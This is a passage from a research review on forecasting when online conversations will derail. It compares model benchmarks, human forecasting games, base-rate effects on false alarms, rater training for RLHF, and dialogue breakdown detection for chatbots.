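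They tried this with BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text. On Wikipedia, as they had hoped, the share of correct alerts that came only at the last moment fell, from 17.5% to 7.5%. But F1 also fell by about half a point. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only when recall and precision (the share of alerts that are right) are both high.

On Reddit, the method's F1 dropped to 61.7, well below the 67.3 that CRAFT scored in the same study. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard attributed this to the data. An automatic scorer found toxic language before the last comment in 31.9% of the Reddit conversations, compared with 0.1% on Wikipedia, where crowdworkers had checked the earlier comments. Cutting a badly labelled conversation into three pieces produces up to three bad examples.

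Going back further than three comments also caused many false alarms. Many conversations that derail probably show no early sign of it, and labelling their polite openings as dangerous trains a model to treat politeness as a warning sign. Training a model on raters' forecasts would cause a similar problem if the raters filled in their early forecasts after learning the ending.

### Thirteen models on one benchmark

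By 2025 there were many competing models, but their results were hard to compare because researchers had tested them differently. Some researchers assumed that the forecaster knew how long the conversation would be, and some didn't tune the threshold. CRAFT's published scores were also partly luck. When Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard averaged ten training runs, they got 64.4% on Wikipedia, and only the best run came close to the original figure.

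Tran and colleagues therefore tested 13 models in the same way, on a larger set of 19,578 ChangeMyView conversations, and averaged five runs of each. These are five of the 13:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Horizon (comments) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 | +1.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% | 4.2 | +1.6 |
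| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 | +1.8 |

Gemma2, an open language model from Google with 9 billion parameters, was the most accurate. It was more accurate than CRAFT only because it raised fewer false alarms; CRAFT predicted more of the attacks and did so earlier.

The last column is a new measure. The usual scoring stops at the first alert, so a model that changes its mind when tempers cool gets no credit for it. Tran and colleagues count a recovery when a model triggers at some point but has gone back to forecasting a civil ending by its final forecast. The recovery is correct if the conversation does stay civil and incorrect if it ends in an attack. With CR correct recoveries and IR incorrect ones among N conversations,

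recovery = CR/N − IR/N

For Gemma2 the measure is 8.4% − 6.6% = 1.8 points. The measure provably equals the accuracy of the final forecast minus the accuracy under the usual scoring, so Gemma2's final forecasts, which it made after seeing everything except the last comment, were right 71.0 + 1.8 = 72.8% of the time. Using only the final forecast and ignoring every earlier alert would have gained just those 1.8 points, so early alerts that the model later dropped are only a small part of the problem.

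Another of their experiments helps show what a trajectory forecast adds to a judgment of one turn. When they gave Gemma2 only the newest comment each time, without the conversation before it, its accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 68.7%. For DeBERTa, another of the stronger models, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 67.9%. Most of these models' accuracy seems to come from detecting a single tense comment, which a turn-level rater could also do. But the context did help with recoveries, where Gemma2's score fell from +1.8 to −4.7 without it. A calm comment looks safe on its own, but a model needs the earlier comments to judge whether the quarrel is over.

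The benchmark also showed that 50%, a natural threshold for an alert, was usually too low. In 28 of 30 training runs of the six best models, the best threshold was higher, and the average was 65%. Tran and colleagues suspect that the models overestimate the danger of a heated moment partway through a conversation because they were trained only on how conversations look just before they end. For example, if an argument flared up at comment 3 and ended with an apology, the models learned from how it looked at the apology rather than at comment 3. Keeping the threshold at 50% lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points.

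All 13 models are small and old by current standards. The largest has 14 billion parameters, and none is newer than 2024. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, reached only 65.1% on the Wikipedia set when Zhang, McKeown and Muresan gave it four worked examples. It predicted an attack in 73.6% of conversations, when half actually led to one. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, which might do much better than 71%.

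### Writing out possible futures

A forecaster can also estimate how likely a conversation is to turn hostile by generating several continuations and counting how many do. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan trained Mistral 7B, an open language model, to continue online arguments, because off-the-shelf models tended not to write the offensive parts. The trained model wrote five continuations of each test conversation. A second model read the conversation with each continuation attached and judged whether it had derailed, and the majority judgment became the forecast.

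On Wikipedia, forecasting from five imagined continuations of a conversation was right 71.4% of the time, against 64.5% for the same kind of model forecasting directly. Accuracy was 68.5% with one continuation and 70.2% with three, and the researchers stopped at five because of the computation required. The continuations weren't always sensible, and a common fault was writing the next comment for the wrong speaker.

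This roughly matches the best model in the 2025 benchmark, but on an easier task. The model was given every comment except the last and had to predict only whether the last one would be an attack, so it never had to decide when to raise an alert. When the researchers gave it just the first two comments and let it generate more until it ended the conversation, accuracy fell to 54.5%, slightly below the 56.0% for forecasting directly. With the first four comments, accuracy was 62.5%, against 61.9% for forecasting directly. Generating the future comments seems to help a lot one turn ahead but hardly at all beyond that, perhaps because each generated comment moves a little further from what people would really say.

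They also reached 93.8% on a set of Reddit conversations, using labels that described each speaker's manner. This result is much less impressive than it sounds because half of those conversations ended in an attack and the other half ended with a comment that changed the original poster's mind. The model therefore had to distinguish quarrels from unusually successful persuasion. An ordinary disagreement that ends in neither way would be harder to classify.

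### GitHub, and moving between sites

Programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, quarrel differently, complaining about unfixed bugs and about maintainers who close their requests. Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Ahead*, collected 159 GitHub threads that turned toxic after a warning sign and 207 that never turned toxic. The warning signs were usually mild. Of those whose tone labellers had classified, 43% expressed bitter frustration and only 6% were insults. In the median toxic thread, the first toxic comment came three comments after the first warning sign. Of the threads that turned toxic, about 64% did so within a day of that sign, but a quarter took more than a week.

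Their forecaster is a language model with two prompts. The first is for a summary of how the participants are treating each other, including their aims, their tone and any moment when tension rose, with no technical detail. The second is for the probability that the conversation will turn toxic, given only the summary. With the open model Qwen 2.5 and a threshold of 30%, the forecaster's F1 was 0.901 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.580 for CRAFT on the same threads. On a separate collection of 308 threads, 65 of them toxic, the new method scored 0.797.

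These are strong results, and a maintainer can read the summaries to see the reason for an alert. But the F1 of 0.901 overstates how well the model would do in practice. Imran and colleagues left out 34 threads in which the labellers could find no warning sign before the toxicity. A real forecaster would have to deal with those too, and if it missed them all, recall would fall from 86% to 71%. The model also made a single forecast just before the first toxic comment, whereas in practice it would have to forecast after every comment and would have many more chances to raise a false alarm. The F1 also depended heavily on the choice of threshold, and was only 0.644 at 50% instead of 30%.

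Thresholds are also the main obstacle to using a forecaster on a new site. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) trained models on one site and tested them on another. They also trained the models to recognise what each speaker was doing, such as criticising, agreeing or apologising, so that the models would rely less on local vocabulary. A language model supplied the training labels from a list of 50 acts. Its agreement with human labels was moderate (kappa 0.53), but rose to 0.88 when the researchers merged the acts into five broad groups.

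The best model trained on Reddit scored 61.5 on Wikipedia, almost as high as the 62.5 from training on Wikipedia itself. The score is the average of the F1 for conversations that derail and the F1 for those that don't, and guessing scores 50. The best model trained on GitHub scored only 36.2 on Reddit, well below guessing.

That failure came mostly from the choice of threshold. Yuan and colleagues also used a measure that needs no threshold and is based only on whether the conversations that derailed got higher probabilities than the others. On that measure, the best model trained on GitHub scored 57.6 on Reddit, where guessing scores 50. On Wikipedia it scored 66.5, almost as good as the 66.9 for a model trained on Wikipedia. So the signs of a coming quarrel carry over from one site to another better than the exact probabilities do. Anyone using a forecaster on a new kind of conversation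 would first need to collect some outcomes there to check how well its probabilities match them.

Yuan and colleagues also object to the standard scoring because one brief spike in the forecast counts as an alert, even if the probability is low for the rest of the conversation. They average the forecasts over the whole conversation instead. This is fairer to a model whose forecast spikes only once, but the average isn't complete until the conversation is over, which is too late for a moderator to use it.

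### How far to trust the labels

All of these scores depend on labels for what really happened, and those labels are less reliable than they look. Tran and colleagues note that only the last comment has a reliable label. Every earlier forecast has to be scored against that same label.

Suppose two editors nearly start a fight at comment 3 and one apologises at comment 4. The conversation is labelled civil, so an alert at comment 3 counts as a false positive, although a sensible observer might well have raised one. When Zhang, Chang and colleagues read through the conversations that their models and volunteers had got wrong, they found some that had looked likely to turn hostile but stayed civil because someone kept calm or made amends. The false positive rate of 34.2% therefore includes both plain mistakes and reasonable warnings about quarrels that people avoided, and the labels don't distinguish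 between them.

The Reddit labels are based on moderators' decisions, so some conversations marked civil probably contain attacks. A more serious problem is that nearly a third of the original Reddit conversations contained toxic language early on. A model that reacts to an insult at comment 3 gets credit for forecasting the removal of comment 6, when it has only detected hostility that is already there, which was already easy to do. The Wikipedia set mostly avoids this problem because people checked the earlier comments, and Gemma2's accuracy there was a little lower, at 69.2%. But the Wikipedia labels are also biased, because an automatic scorer chose the candidates and three people had to agree on each attack, so the set contains few subtle ones.

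Matching the conversations, by contrast, lowers the scores. Each conversation that derails is paired with a civil one of similar length on the same subject, so forecasters can't use the fact that discussions of some subjects, such as politics, turn hostile more often than others. A real moderator could use that knowledge.

### Most alerts would be wrong

Because of the matching, half of the test conversations derail, far more than on a real forum. None of these studies measured how often whole conversations derail, but the figure of 1% for antisocial Wikipedia comments gives a rough idea. If antisocial comments fell at random, about 5% of five-comment conversations would contain one. They probably cluster in a few conversations, and some come from vandals or appear in the first comment, so the share of civil conversations that later derail is probably below 5%.

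Gemma2 had a recall of 76.1% and a false positive rate of 34.2%. If those rates held elsewhere, this is what it would do with 1,000 conversations:

| Base rate | Derailments caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 380 of 500 | 171 | 69% |
| 5% | 38 of 50 | 325 | 10% |
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 339 | 2% |

About two in three of the model's alerts are correct on the benchmark, but only one in ten, or one in fifty, would be correct on a site where most people get along.

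An alert is 2.2 times as likely in a conversation that will derail as in one that won't (76.1 / 34.2), so it multiplies the prior odds of derailment by 2.2. This is a useful warning if the odds were even, but odds of 1 to 99 rise only to about 1 to 45, and a moderator learns very little.

At the same recall, half of the alerts would be right only if the false positive rate fell from 34% to 4% at a base rate of 5%, or to 0.8% at a base rate of 1%. A higher threshold would lower this rate, but the model would then miss more attacks. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil noted in 2019 that real derailment is rare enough to call for a stricter threshold, but left open whether the loss of recall would be acceptable in practice.

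The GitHub forecaster looks much better by this measure. On the separate collection of threads, it caught 55 of 65 toxic ones and raised about 18 false alarms among the 243 others, a false positive rate of roughly 7%. If 5% of threads turned toxic, about 38% of its alerts would be correct. It would probably do worse if it had to forecast after every comment, for the reasons above, but even if its false positive rate doubled, about one alert in four would be correct.

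### Giving forecasts to users and moderators

How much false alarms matter depends on who receives them and what they do next. Tran and colleagues describe ConvoWizard, a tool that gives forecasts to the people who are arguing. It shows a user how likely the conversation is to derail and whether the reply they are drafting would raise or lower the tension. Comparing the risk before and after a reply is the same idea as the advantage of a reply in reinforcement learning, except that the user makes the adjustment instead of a training algorithm. A false alarm here does little harm, since the worst likely result is that someone rereads a comment that needed no changes.

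Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil tested the tool with ChangeMyView users for *Thread With Caution* (2022). According to Imran and colleagues, the participants found phrasing the easiest sign to use, and gave examples such as addressing the other person as "you". This fits the politeness cues from Wikipedia quite well. The researchers also concluded that the balance of errors is crucial, because too many false alarms make a tool less helpful and too many misses make it less effective. It also matters that a forecast can recover, because a warning that stays on the screen after a user softens a reply suggests that the effort was pointless.

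Moderators have less time for each conversation, so false alarms are a bigger problem for them. For *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022), Schluger, Chang and colleagues developed a system to point moderators to discussions that might soon turn uncivil, and tested whether it was feasible. Wikipedia's moderators already make such forecasts informally, by judging the tone of a discussion. They also have to act fairly quickly, because a discussion there has probably died if nobody has commented for two or three days. A list of conversations ranked by risk would suit this work better than a stream of alerts, since moderators could start with the riskiest and stop when they ran out of time.

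Schluger and colleagues also worried about misuse, such as a moderator shutting down a conversation or blaming someone for an attack that has only been predicted. With Gemma2's error rates and a base rate of 1%, a moderator who locked every flagged thread would close about 45 harmless conversations for each one that was going to end in an attack.

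## How well people forecast

Human raters might raise fewer false alarms than the models do, since most people have a lot of experience with arguments. Researchers have tested this in only a few small studies, but the results give some idea of what to expect.

### Choosing between two openings

Zhang and colleagues ran the first test in their 2018 research on Wikipedia. They gave volunteers the same task as their models, which was to read the opening exchanges of two conversations and pick the one that would end in an attack. Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority chose correctly in 72 of them.

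One pair of conversations in the paper comes from the talk page about the Dyatlov Pass incident, in which nine Soviet hikers died in 1959. In the first, an editor demands to know why the article leaves out a theory about foreign agents, and another editor answers with a sarcastic question. In the second, an editor wonders whether a certain newspaper is a reliable source and offers to look for more sources. Most readers would probably expect the first conversation to go badly.

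The majority vote of the three volunteers was right 72% of the time, but with only 100 pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 80%. If the volunteers made their mistakes independently, each would need to be right only about 65% of the time for the majority to reach 72%.

People and models seem to rely on similar signs. The statistical model based on politeness cues correctly predicted 80% of the pairs that the volunteers got right, although its accuracy over the whole dataset was 61.6%. If its accuracy was similar on this sample, it must have been wrong about most of the pairs that the volunteers got wrong, probably because some openings are misleading.

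Choosing between two conversations is easier than making a live forecast. The volunteers knew that exactly one of the two would end in an attack, so they only had to decide which looked worse. A live forecaster must also decide how bad a conversation should look before raising an alert. A standard model of such judgments gives a rough estimate of the difference. It assumes that readers' impressions of tension in civil and hostile conversations follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Under this model, a panel that picks correctly between two conversations 72% of the time would classify single conversations correctly only about 66% of the time, even with the best possible cut-off.

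False alarms also add up when a live forecaster decides again after every comment. If the chance of a false alarm is an independent 5% at each of six comments, the chance of at least one is 26%. But a live forecaster reads more than two comments, which may offset some of these errors.

### A live forecasting game

In 2026, Kim and colleagues turned the live task into a game and tested nine volunteers, all university students. Each player saw a ChangeMyView conversation one comment at a time, and after each comment could either reveal the next one or guess that the conversation would go awry. Players aimed to read civil conversations to the end and to stop the others before the attack appeared. They found out after each conversation whether they had been right, and could compare total scores after each round.

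After a warm-up that didn't count, everyone played two rounds of ten conversations, half of which ended in an attack. In the second round, players got conversations that others had judged in the first, so nobody saw the same one twice. Each round produced 90 judgments, 45 of civil conversations and 45 of conversations that derailed.

In the first round, the players raised false alarms in 11 of the 45 civil conversations (24.4%) and caught 22 of the 45 attacks (48.9%). In the second round, they raised 7 false alarms (15.6%) and caught 25 attacks (55.6%), so their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Gemma2, the most accurate model in the 2025 benchmark, raised false alarms in 36.2% of the civil conversations in the same sample, more than twice the players' rate in the second round.

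The published precision for round two is 75.9%, but these counts give 78% (25 correct alerts out of 32). The difference may come from averaging over players instead of pooling their judgments, and it is too small to matter here.

The small sample is a bigger concern. For 7 false alarms in 45 conversations, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 29%. For 25 attacks caught out of 45, it runs from about 41% to 69%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because nine people made all the judgments and one unusually cautious player could shift the totals. The players' false positive rate in round two was probably lower than the model's 36.2%, which is well above the range. The improvement between rounds is much less certain. Kim and colleagues suggest that people learn to avoid false alarms with experience, but the players raised only four fewer false alarms and caught three more attacks in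 round two, which could easily be luck.

### Waiting for tempers to cool

The players raised fewer false alarms, but this doesn't seem to be just because they needed to see more tension before acting. Kim and colleagues checked this by averaging Gemma2's risk estimates at the moments when players raised alerts. The average was 0.61, compared with 0.72 when the model raised its own alerts, so the players often acted on conversations that the model rated as less risky.

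The players' alerts differed more from the model's in their timing. After 61% of the model's alerts, its estimate fell when the next comment arrived, so the argument seemed to be cooling down. This happened after only 24% of the players' alerts. Kim and colleagues conclude that people wait selectively, reading another comment before deciding if they expect the tension to subside.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The model raises an alert only when its estimate is high, and an unusually high estimate tends to fall at the next reading even if little has changed. The players' alerts didn't depend on the model's estimate, so this affected them less. A fairer comparison uses only the moments when the model raised a false alarm. Its estimate fell afterwards in 71.6% of these cases, and in 78.6% of those where a player had chosen to wait. This still suggests that people can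 sense when an argument will calm down, but the difference is only seven percentage points. The comparison also relies on the model's own measure of tension, because nobody recorded how tense the players thought each comment was.

### Ten imagined replies

Kim and colleagues then gave Gemma2 a rule for waiting. They had a practical reason to do so, since 62% of users in the earlier trial of ConvoWizard had reported false alarms as a common problem. The rule works like this:

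1. After each comment, Gemma2 estimates the probability that the conversation will derail. If the estimate is below the threshold, the system waits for the next comment.
2. If the estimate is above the threshold, a second language model writes ten possible next replies. This model is a version of Llama 3.1 that the researchers trained on ChangeMyView conversations.
3. Gemma2 reads the conversation again with each imagined reply attached and makes ten new estimates. A reply counts as calm if it doesn't take the estimate above the threshold.
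4. If more than seven of the ten replies are calm, the system waits. Otherwise it raises an alert.
5. If the system has waited and a real comment arrives, it starts again from the first step.

In one conversation about Leonardo DiCaprio's much younger girlfriends, a user asked another whether they really thought people shouldn't be allowed to call him creepy. Gemma2's estimate rose to 0.65, which would normally have set off an alert, but the system waited because nine of the ten imagined replies were calm. The real reply brought the estimate down to 0.50. The user then explained that they had been genuinely confused about the other person's opinion, and the conversation stayed civil.

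The rule failed in a conversation about religion. One user told another that their comment contributed nothing, and the estimate again reached 0.65, with nine of the ten imagined replies calm. The next comment lowered the estimate to 0.47, but it ended with a sarcastic question unlike anything in the imagined replies. Two comments later a moderator removed an attack, and the estimate had never gone back above the threshold. The system correctly forecast a calmer next comment but was wrong about where the conversation was heading, which is a risk for any method that forecasts only the next comment.

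On the full set of test conversations, the rule lowered the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7% and recall from 76.1% to 68.4%. In 1,000 conversations, half of which derail, that means about 38 fewer false alarms and about 38 more missed attacks. Accuracy therefore stayed at 70.9%.

The obvious alternative is to raise the threshold. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods at equal false positive rates, and even chose the alternative's thresholds using the test results. The table shows this comparison and the players' results. The patient version of the rule waits if just two of the ten replies are calm.

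| Forecaster | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players, round one | 62.2% | 48.9% | 24.4% |
| Players, round two | 70.0% | 55.6% | 15.6% |
| Gemma2 | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
| Gemma2 with the waiting rule | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemma2 with a higher threshold | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% |
| Gemma2 with the patient rule | 67.2% | 51.3% | 16.8% |
| Gemma2 with a much higher threshold | 66.5% | 49.8% | 16.6% |

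The waiting rule caught only 1.6 percentage points more attacks than a higher threshold with the same false positive rate. Raising the threshold therefore achieves most of the reduction in false alarms without imagining any replies. The imagined replies do contain some information, though. When the system waited at random instead, its accuracy fell to 69.4%. When it waited because of calm replies, the estimate fell after the next real comment 83.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% after an ordinary alert.

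The table also shows that a model with a much higher threshold has nearly the same false positive rate as the players in round two, and catches 49.8% of attacks, compared with their 55.6%. So most of the players' advantage in false positives came from accepting more missed attacks. They may also have been better at telling the two kinds of conversation apart, but a six-point difference is well within the margin of error for 45 conversations.

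The rule didn't help on Wikipedia. It lowered the false positive rate only from 36.7% to 35.3%, and accuracy fell slightly. A higher threshold would have worked better there. The researchers' filtering left that dataset with few arguments that flare up and then recover. The benefit of waiting depends on how often arguments recover and could be quite different in conversations with an assistant.

When few conversations derail, most alerts are false, whether they come from people or from a model using the waiting rule. If 5% of conversations derailed and the error rates stayed the same, 10% of Gemma2's alerts would be correct without the waiting rule and 12% with it. For the players in round two, 16% would be correct.

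The game also recorded only alerts, so a player who stayed silent may have thought an attack was 10% or 45% likely. Neither study of derailment asked people for probabilities, so neither shows how well calibrated people are.

### Forecasting enjoyment

Psychologists have found that people consistently underestimate how enjoyable their own conversations will remain. In *Keep Talking*, Kardas, Schroeder and O'Brien (2021) had pairs of strangers talk in a laboratory for a few minutes, then asked how much they would enjoy continuing. People expected the conversation to become less enjoyable, but it generally didn't.

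In the first experiment, 100 pairs answered get-to-know-you questions and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7. Half of the pairs then predicted their enjoyment of four more sessions, while the other half had those sessions. The pairs who predicted expected enjoyment to fall by 0.18 points per session, but the pairs who kept talking reported no statistically distinguishable change (+0.05 points per session).

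The second experiment compared people's forecasts with their own experience. Fifty pairs talked freely for five three-minute sessions and predicted beforehand how much they would enjoy the last four. They expected enjoyment to fall by 0.15 points per session, but it stayed almost exactly level. Over four sessions the error came to only about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and half of the pairs did enjoy themselves less over time, compared with the 70% that had expected to. But many people erred in the same direction, so averaging the forecasts of a large group wouldn't remove the error.

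The main reason seems to be that people underestimate how much they will find to talk about. In the second experiment, they expected to have less and less to say, but the amount they reported stayed level. Their forecasts of awkwardness, however, were about right. Kardas and colleagues argue that topics nobody has raised yet don't easily come to mind, so people expect to have less to talk about than they actually do.

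In another experiment, people who were asked to imagine in detail what they would discuss before making their predictions forecast more accurately. This might help raters too, and writing down two or three likely next messages before giving a probability takes little time. It is also similar to what Gemma2 did with its ten generated replies. But nobody in these experiments was forecasting a quarrel, and imagining a hostile reply in detail could instead make an attack seem more likely than it is.

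Bad forecasts also affected people's choices. In the last experiment, participants preferred to spend less time talking and more time alone than would have maximized their enjoyment, even when enjoyment was their goal. According to Chicago Booth's *You Have More to Say than You Think*, a summary of the research, the expected decline didn't appear even in 30-minute conversations, and people who had to continue ended up happier than those who stopped. People who stopped early also never found out that their forecasts were wrong. Similarly, a moderator who closes a tense thread can't find out whether it would have calmed down.

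These speakers were forecasting their own feelings. An outside rater reading a transcript might avoid some of their mistakes, but also knows less about what either person is likely to say next.

### Judging couples from three minutes of video

Studies of marriage come closer to a rater's position, because strangers watch a couple talk and forecast the couple's future. Ebling and Levenson (2003), in *Who Are the Marital Experts?*, showed three-minute recordings of ten married couples to nine groups of people, including marital therapists, marriage researchers, newlyweds, recently divorced people and people in long marriages. The viewers judged how satisfied each couple was and whether the couple was likely to divorce.

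People with close personal experience of marriage judged the couples' current satisfaction better than the professionals did. But neither professional training nor personal experience was associated with better predictions of divorce. An excerpt from Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink* on BookBrowse describes what appears to be the same test and reports that almost 200 people were right 53.8% of the time, just above chance.

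Ten couples is a very small sample, and adding more judges doesn't fix that. If two of the ten behaved untypically on camera, they would mislead almost every judge. Divorce is also much further away than the next few comments in an argument, and it depends on a lot that a three-minute recording can't show.

Even so, such recordings seem to contain useful information. For *Predicting divorce among newlyweds from the first three minutes* (1999), researchers recorded 124 newlywed couples discussing a disagreement and had coders label the emotions the couples expressed. The balance of positive and negative emotion in the first three minutes helped predict which couples would divorce over the next six years. Untrained people can apparently do something similar without the coders' detailed system. In *Reading Others' Emotions*, untrained raters scored how much hostility, distress, empathy and affection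 couples showed. Their pooled scores were reliable and linked to whether the couples were still together five years later.

The difference is in what the researchers asked. Untrained people can describe how two people are treating each other, but they may not know how much weight to give each sign when forecasting. A statistical model can estimate those weights from cases where the outcome is known. For an assistant, raters could score how frustrated the user sounds or whether the assistant has asked anything about the other side, and a model could learn from finished conversations what those scores predict. Researchers would have to choose the right questions in advance, which a direct forecast doesn't require. This approach also needs far more couples or conversations than these studies had, because a link found in one sample may not hold in the next.

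### Teaching raters to look ahead

Another approach is to train the raters. In the delivery van study, people comparing two short drives already gave some weight to where each drive left the van. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes several attempts to change this habit, using a similar game. The researchers tried to get some people to judge each drive only by the points the van collected during it (partial return), and others to judge by regret, which also accounts for the best result still available afterwards.

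They began by showing people the relevant number next to each drive, without telling them to use it. People's choices shifted clearly toward whichever number they saw. This shows that people will use information about the future if they have it, but it isn't a practical method, because a company that could already calculate the number wouldn't need to ask raters.

Next, the researchers taught people to work out the number for themselves, using a worked example and practice with feedback. Each group had ten people, who each compared 50 pairs of drives. Both kinds of training again had a clear effect. Reward functions trained on answers from people who had learned regret also led to near-optimal driving more often than those trained on answers from an untrained group.

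However, a company would need raters to apply the lesson to something new. The researchers tested this by training other people in the same way and then giving them a different game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth and the points worked differently. Those who had learned to count only immediate points kept doing so in the new game. On this measure, those who had learned to calculate regret chose no differently from people without the training. They also reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game had tired them.

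Finally, the researchers changed only the question, which in the neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" One group of nine people instead saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and their choices moved slightly toward partial return. Another nine saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and any shift toward regret was too small to distinguish from chance.

| What the researchers changed | Shift toward immediate points | Shift toward regret |
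|---|---|---|
| Showed the number on screen | Clear | Clear |
| Taught people to calculate it | Clear | Clear |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | Clear | None |
| Reworded the question | Small | Too small to be sure |

It seems easier to make people ignore the future than to make them consider it more. This may be because they were already considering it, which would leave little room for improvement. In the spaceship game, the choices of people without special training fitted regret better than the choices of people trained on partial return fitted partial return.

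The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could lead to a bad result. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would judge each drive by its outcome. The only statistically clear shift in people's choices was toward regret, which measures the quality of the decisions and leaves out luck. This is a reason to test the wording of a forecast question about conversations on real raters before using it.

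All of these experiments measured whether people's choices fitted a formula, not whether people could foresee what would happen. Foreseeing what will happen is much harder in a conversation than in a game with known rules. The researchers suggest that quick, intuitive training might work better than teaching people to calculate, but they haven't tested it.

Studying examples with known outcomes may not help much either. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) had seven graduate students read a language model's complete reasoning about harmful requests and predict whether its final answer would be safe. Agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.50) among those given only instructions. Among those also given 100 labelled examples, kappa was 0.29 and accuracy was slightly lower, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant patterns such as the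 length of the reasoning.

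## Forecasting failure when one speaker is a machine

A conversation with an assistant is more likely to fail because the assistant misunderstands a request or never finishes the task than because the two trade insults, which is rare. Research on quarrels is therefore only indirect evidence about how well anyone could forecast these failures. Some researchers have studied the failures directly, first with simple chatbots and more recently with booking services and AI agents.

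### Rating whether a user could carry on

The closest precedent for asking raters to look ahead is the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge (DBDC), a series of competitions to build programs that notice when a chatbot has said something its user will struggle to answer. Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, in *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge*, describe the first competition, which took place in October 2015. People chatted in Japanese with a chatbot for about ten messages on each side. Annotators then gave each of the chatbot's messages one of three labels:

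- Not a breakdown: it is easy to continue the conversation.
- Possible breakdown: it is difficult to continue smoothly.
- Breakdown: it is difficult to continue at all.

In one example, the chatbot says it's nice to go shopping alone, and a few messages later says it's fun to go shopping with somebody. A user could reasonably be unsure how to reply.

These labels are only slightly forward-looking. For each turn, annotators imagined themselves as the user and judged how hard it would be to continue the conversation with the next message. They didn't predict whether the conversation would break down later, because the organisers thought this would be too difficult and close to random guessing, though they don't report testing this. Later events couldn't prove an annotator wrong, since every conversation ran to the same length whatever the chatbot said.

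For the third competition, 30 annotators labelled each chatbot message in the English data. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein, 2019) gives the most common label for each of 6,150 messages. Combining its counts gives 34% not a breakdown, 25% possible breakdown and 41% breakdown. The chatbots were so poor that most of their messages were labelled as at least a possible breakdown.

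Agreement was low. In the first competition's test data, also with 30 annotators per message, kappa was 0.20 for the three labels and 0.27 when the organisers merged the two kinds of breakdown. Agreement was higher, at 0.28 and 0.40, on an earlier set that researchers had labelled, perhaps because researchers have some idea of how a chatbot is likely to behave. For the third competition, DBDC's organisers left out check questions to catch careless annotators because the task was so subjective. They later had part of the English data relabelled, requiring each annotator to work through a whole conversation in order, and agreement rose slightly.

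Raters can agree much more when asked a different question. Choi and colleagues had two annotators read conversations with a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa and mark, after each turn, whether the user was satisfied, based on the conversation so far. Kappa was 0.75, but the comparison isn't exact because these annotators chose between only two labels and had a written list of things to consider, such as whether the chatbot had stayed on topic.

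### Scoring a divided panel

Because annotators agreed so little, a single correct label for each message leaves out many of their judgments. In the first competition's three-label scoring, a message got its most common label only if more than half of the annotators chose it, and otherwise counted as not a breakdown. If 14 of 30 annotators chose breakdown, 13 chose possible breakdown and 3 chose not a breakdown, the message counted as not a breakdown.

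The organisers therefore also had each program predict how the annotators would split, and scored the distance between the predicted and actual shares. The two kinds of scoring favoured different programs. The program that was best at finding breakdowns of either kind, with an F1 of 0.80, predicted the annotators' shares poorly. The best predictor of those shares had an F1 of only 0.24 because it rarely labelled anything a breakdown.

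The same method would suit forecasts, since disagreement among annotators is useful information. If 60% of annotators call a message a breakdown, that figure measures how their opinions divide, not the user's chance of giving up. Researchers would have to check it against real outcomes before treating it as a probability.

### Language models on the same task

The third competition was hard for programs that predated large language models. Choi and colleagues' system chose the correct one of three labels 50.6% of the time, compared with 39.4% for always answering "breakdown".

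Researchers now usually merge the two kinds of breakdown and ask a yes-or-no question. Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, tested ten language models on this question using data from the fifth competition. The best scores were 85.5% in English and 89.0% in Japanese, compared with 77.9% and 76.7% for the best earlier system. These scores come from a random tenth of the data, or about 195 English messages, so the English score could easily be off by five points. The best score on the full English set was 84.0%.

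In *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025), GPT-4o scored 66.9% in English and 84.2% in Japanese. Judging by the paper's other figures, about 65% of the English messages counted as breakdowns, so always answering "breakdown" would have done almost as well. GPT-4o scored over 80% in English in the tests by Ghassel and colleagues, and the cause of the difference is unclear. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better.

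Ghassel and colleagues also compared each model's stated confidence with the share of annotators who saw a breakdown. Showing GPT-4o two clear examples beforehand reduced the average squared gap by about 22%, while showing it two examples that had divided the annotators reduced it by about 45%. Human raters might benefit from borderline examples too, but this experiment didn't test this.

### Forecasting failed bookings

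In *TRACER*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) ask whether a conversation, given what has been said so far, will end without the user getting what they came for. Their main data are conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants and similar services between two people, one of whom plays the booking system. A conversation about something bookable fails when there is no confirmed booking. If the user only wants information, the conversation fails when the system's final record of the request doesn't match the user's original goal. About one conversation in five fails.

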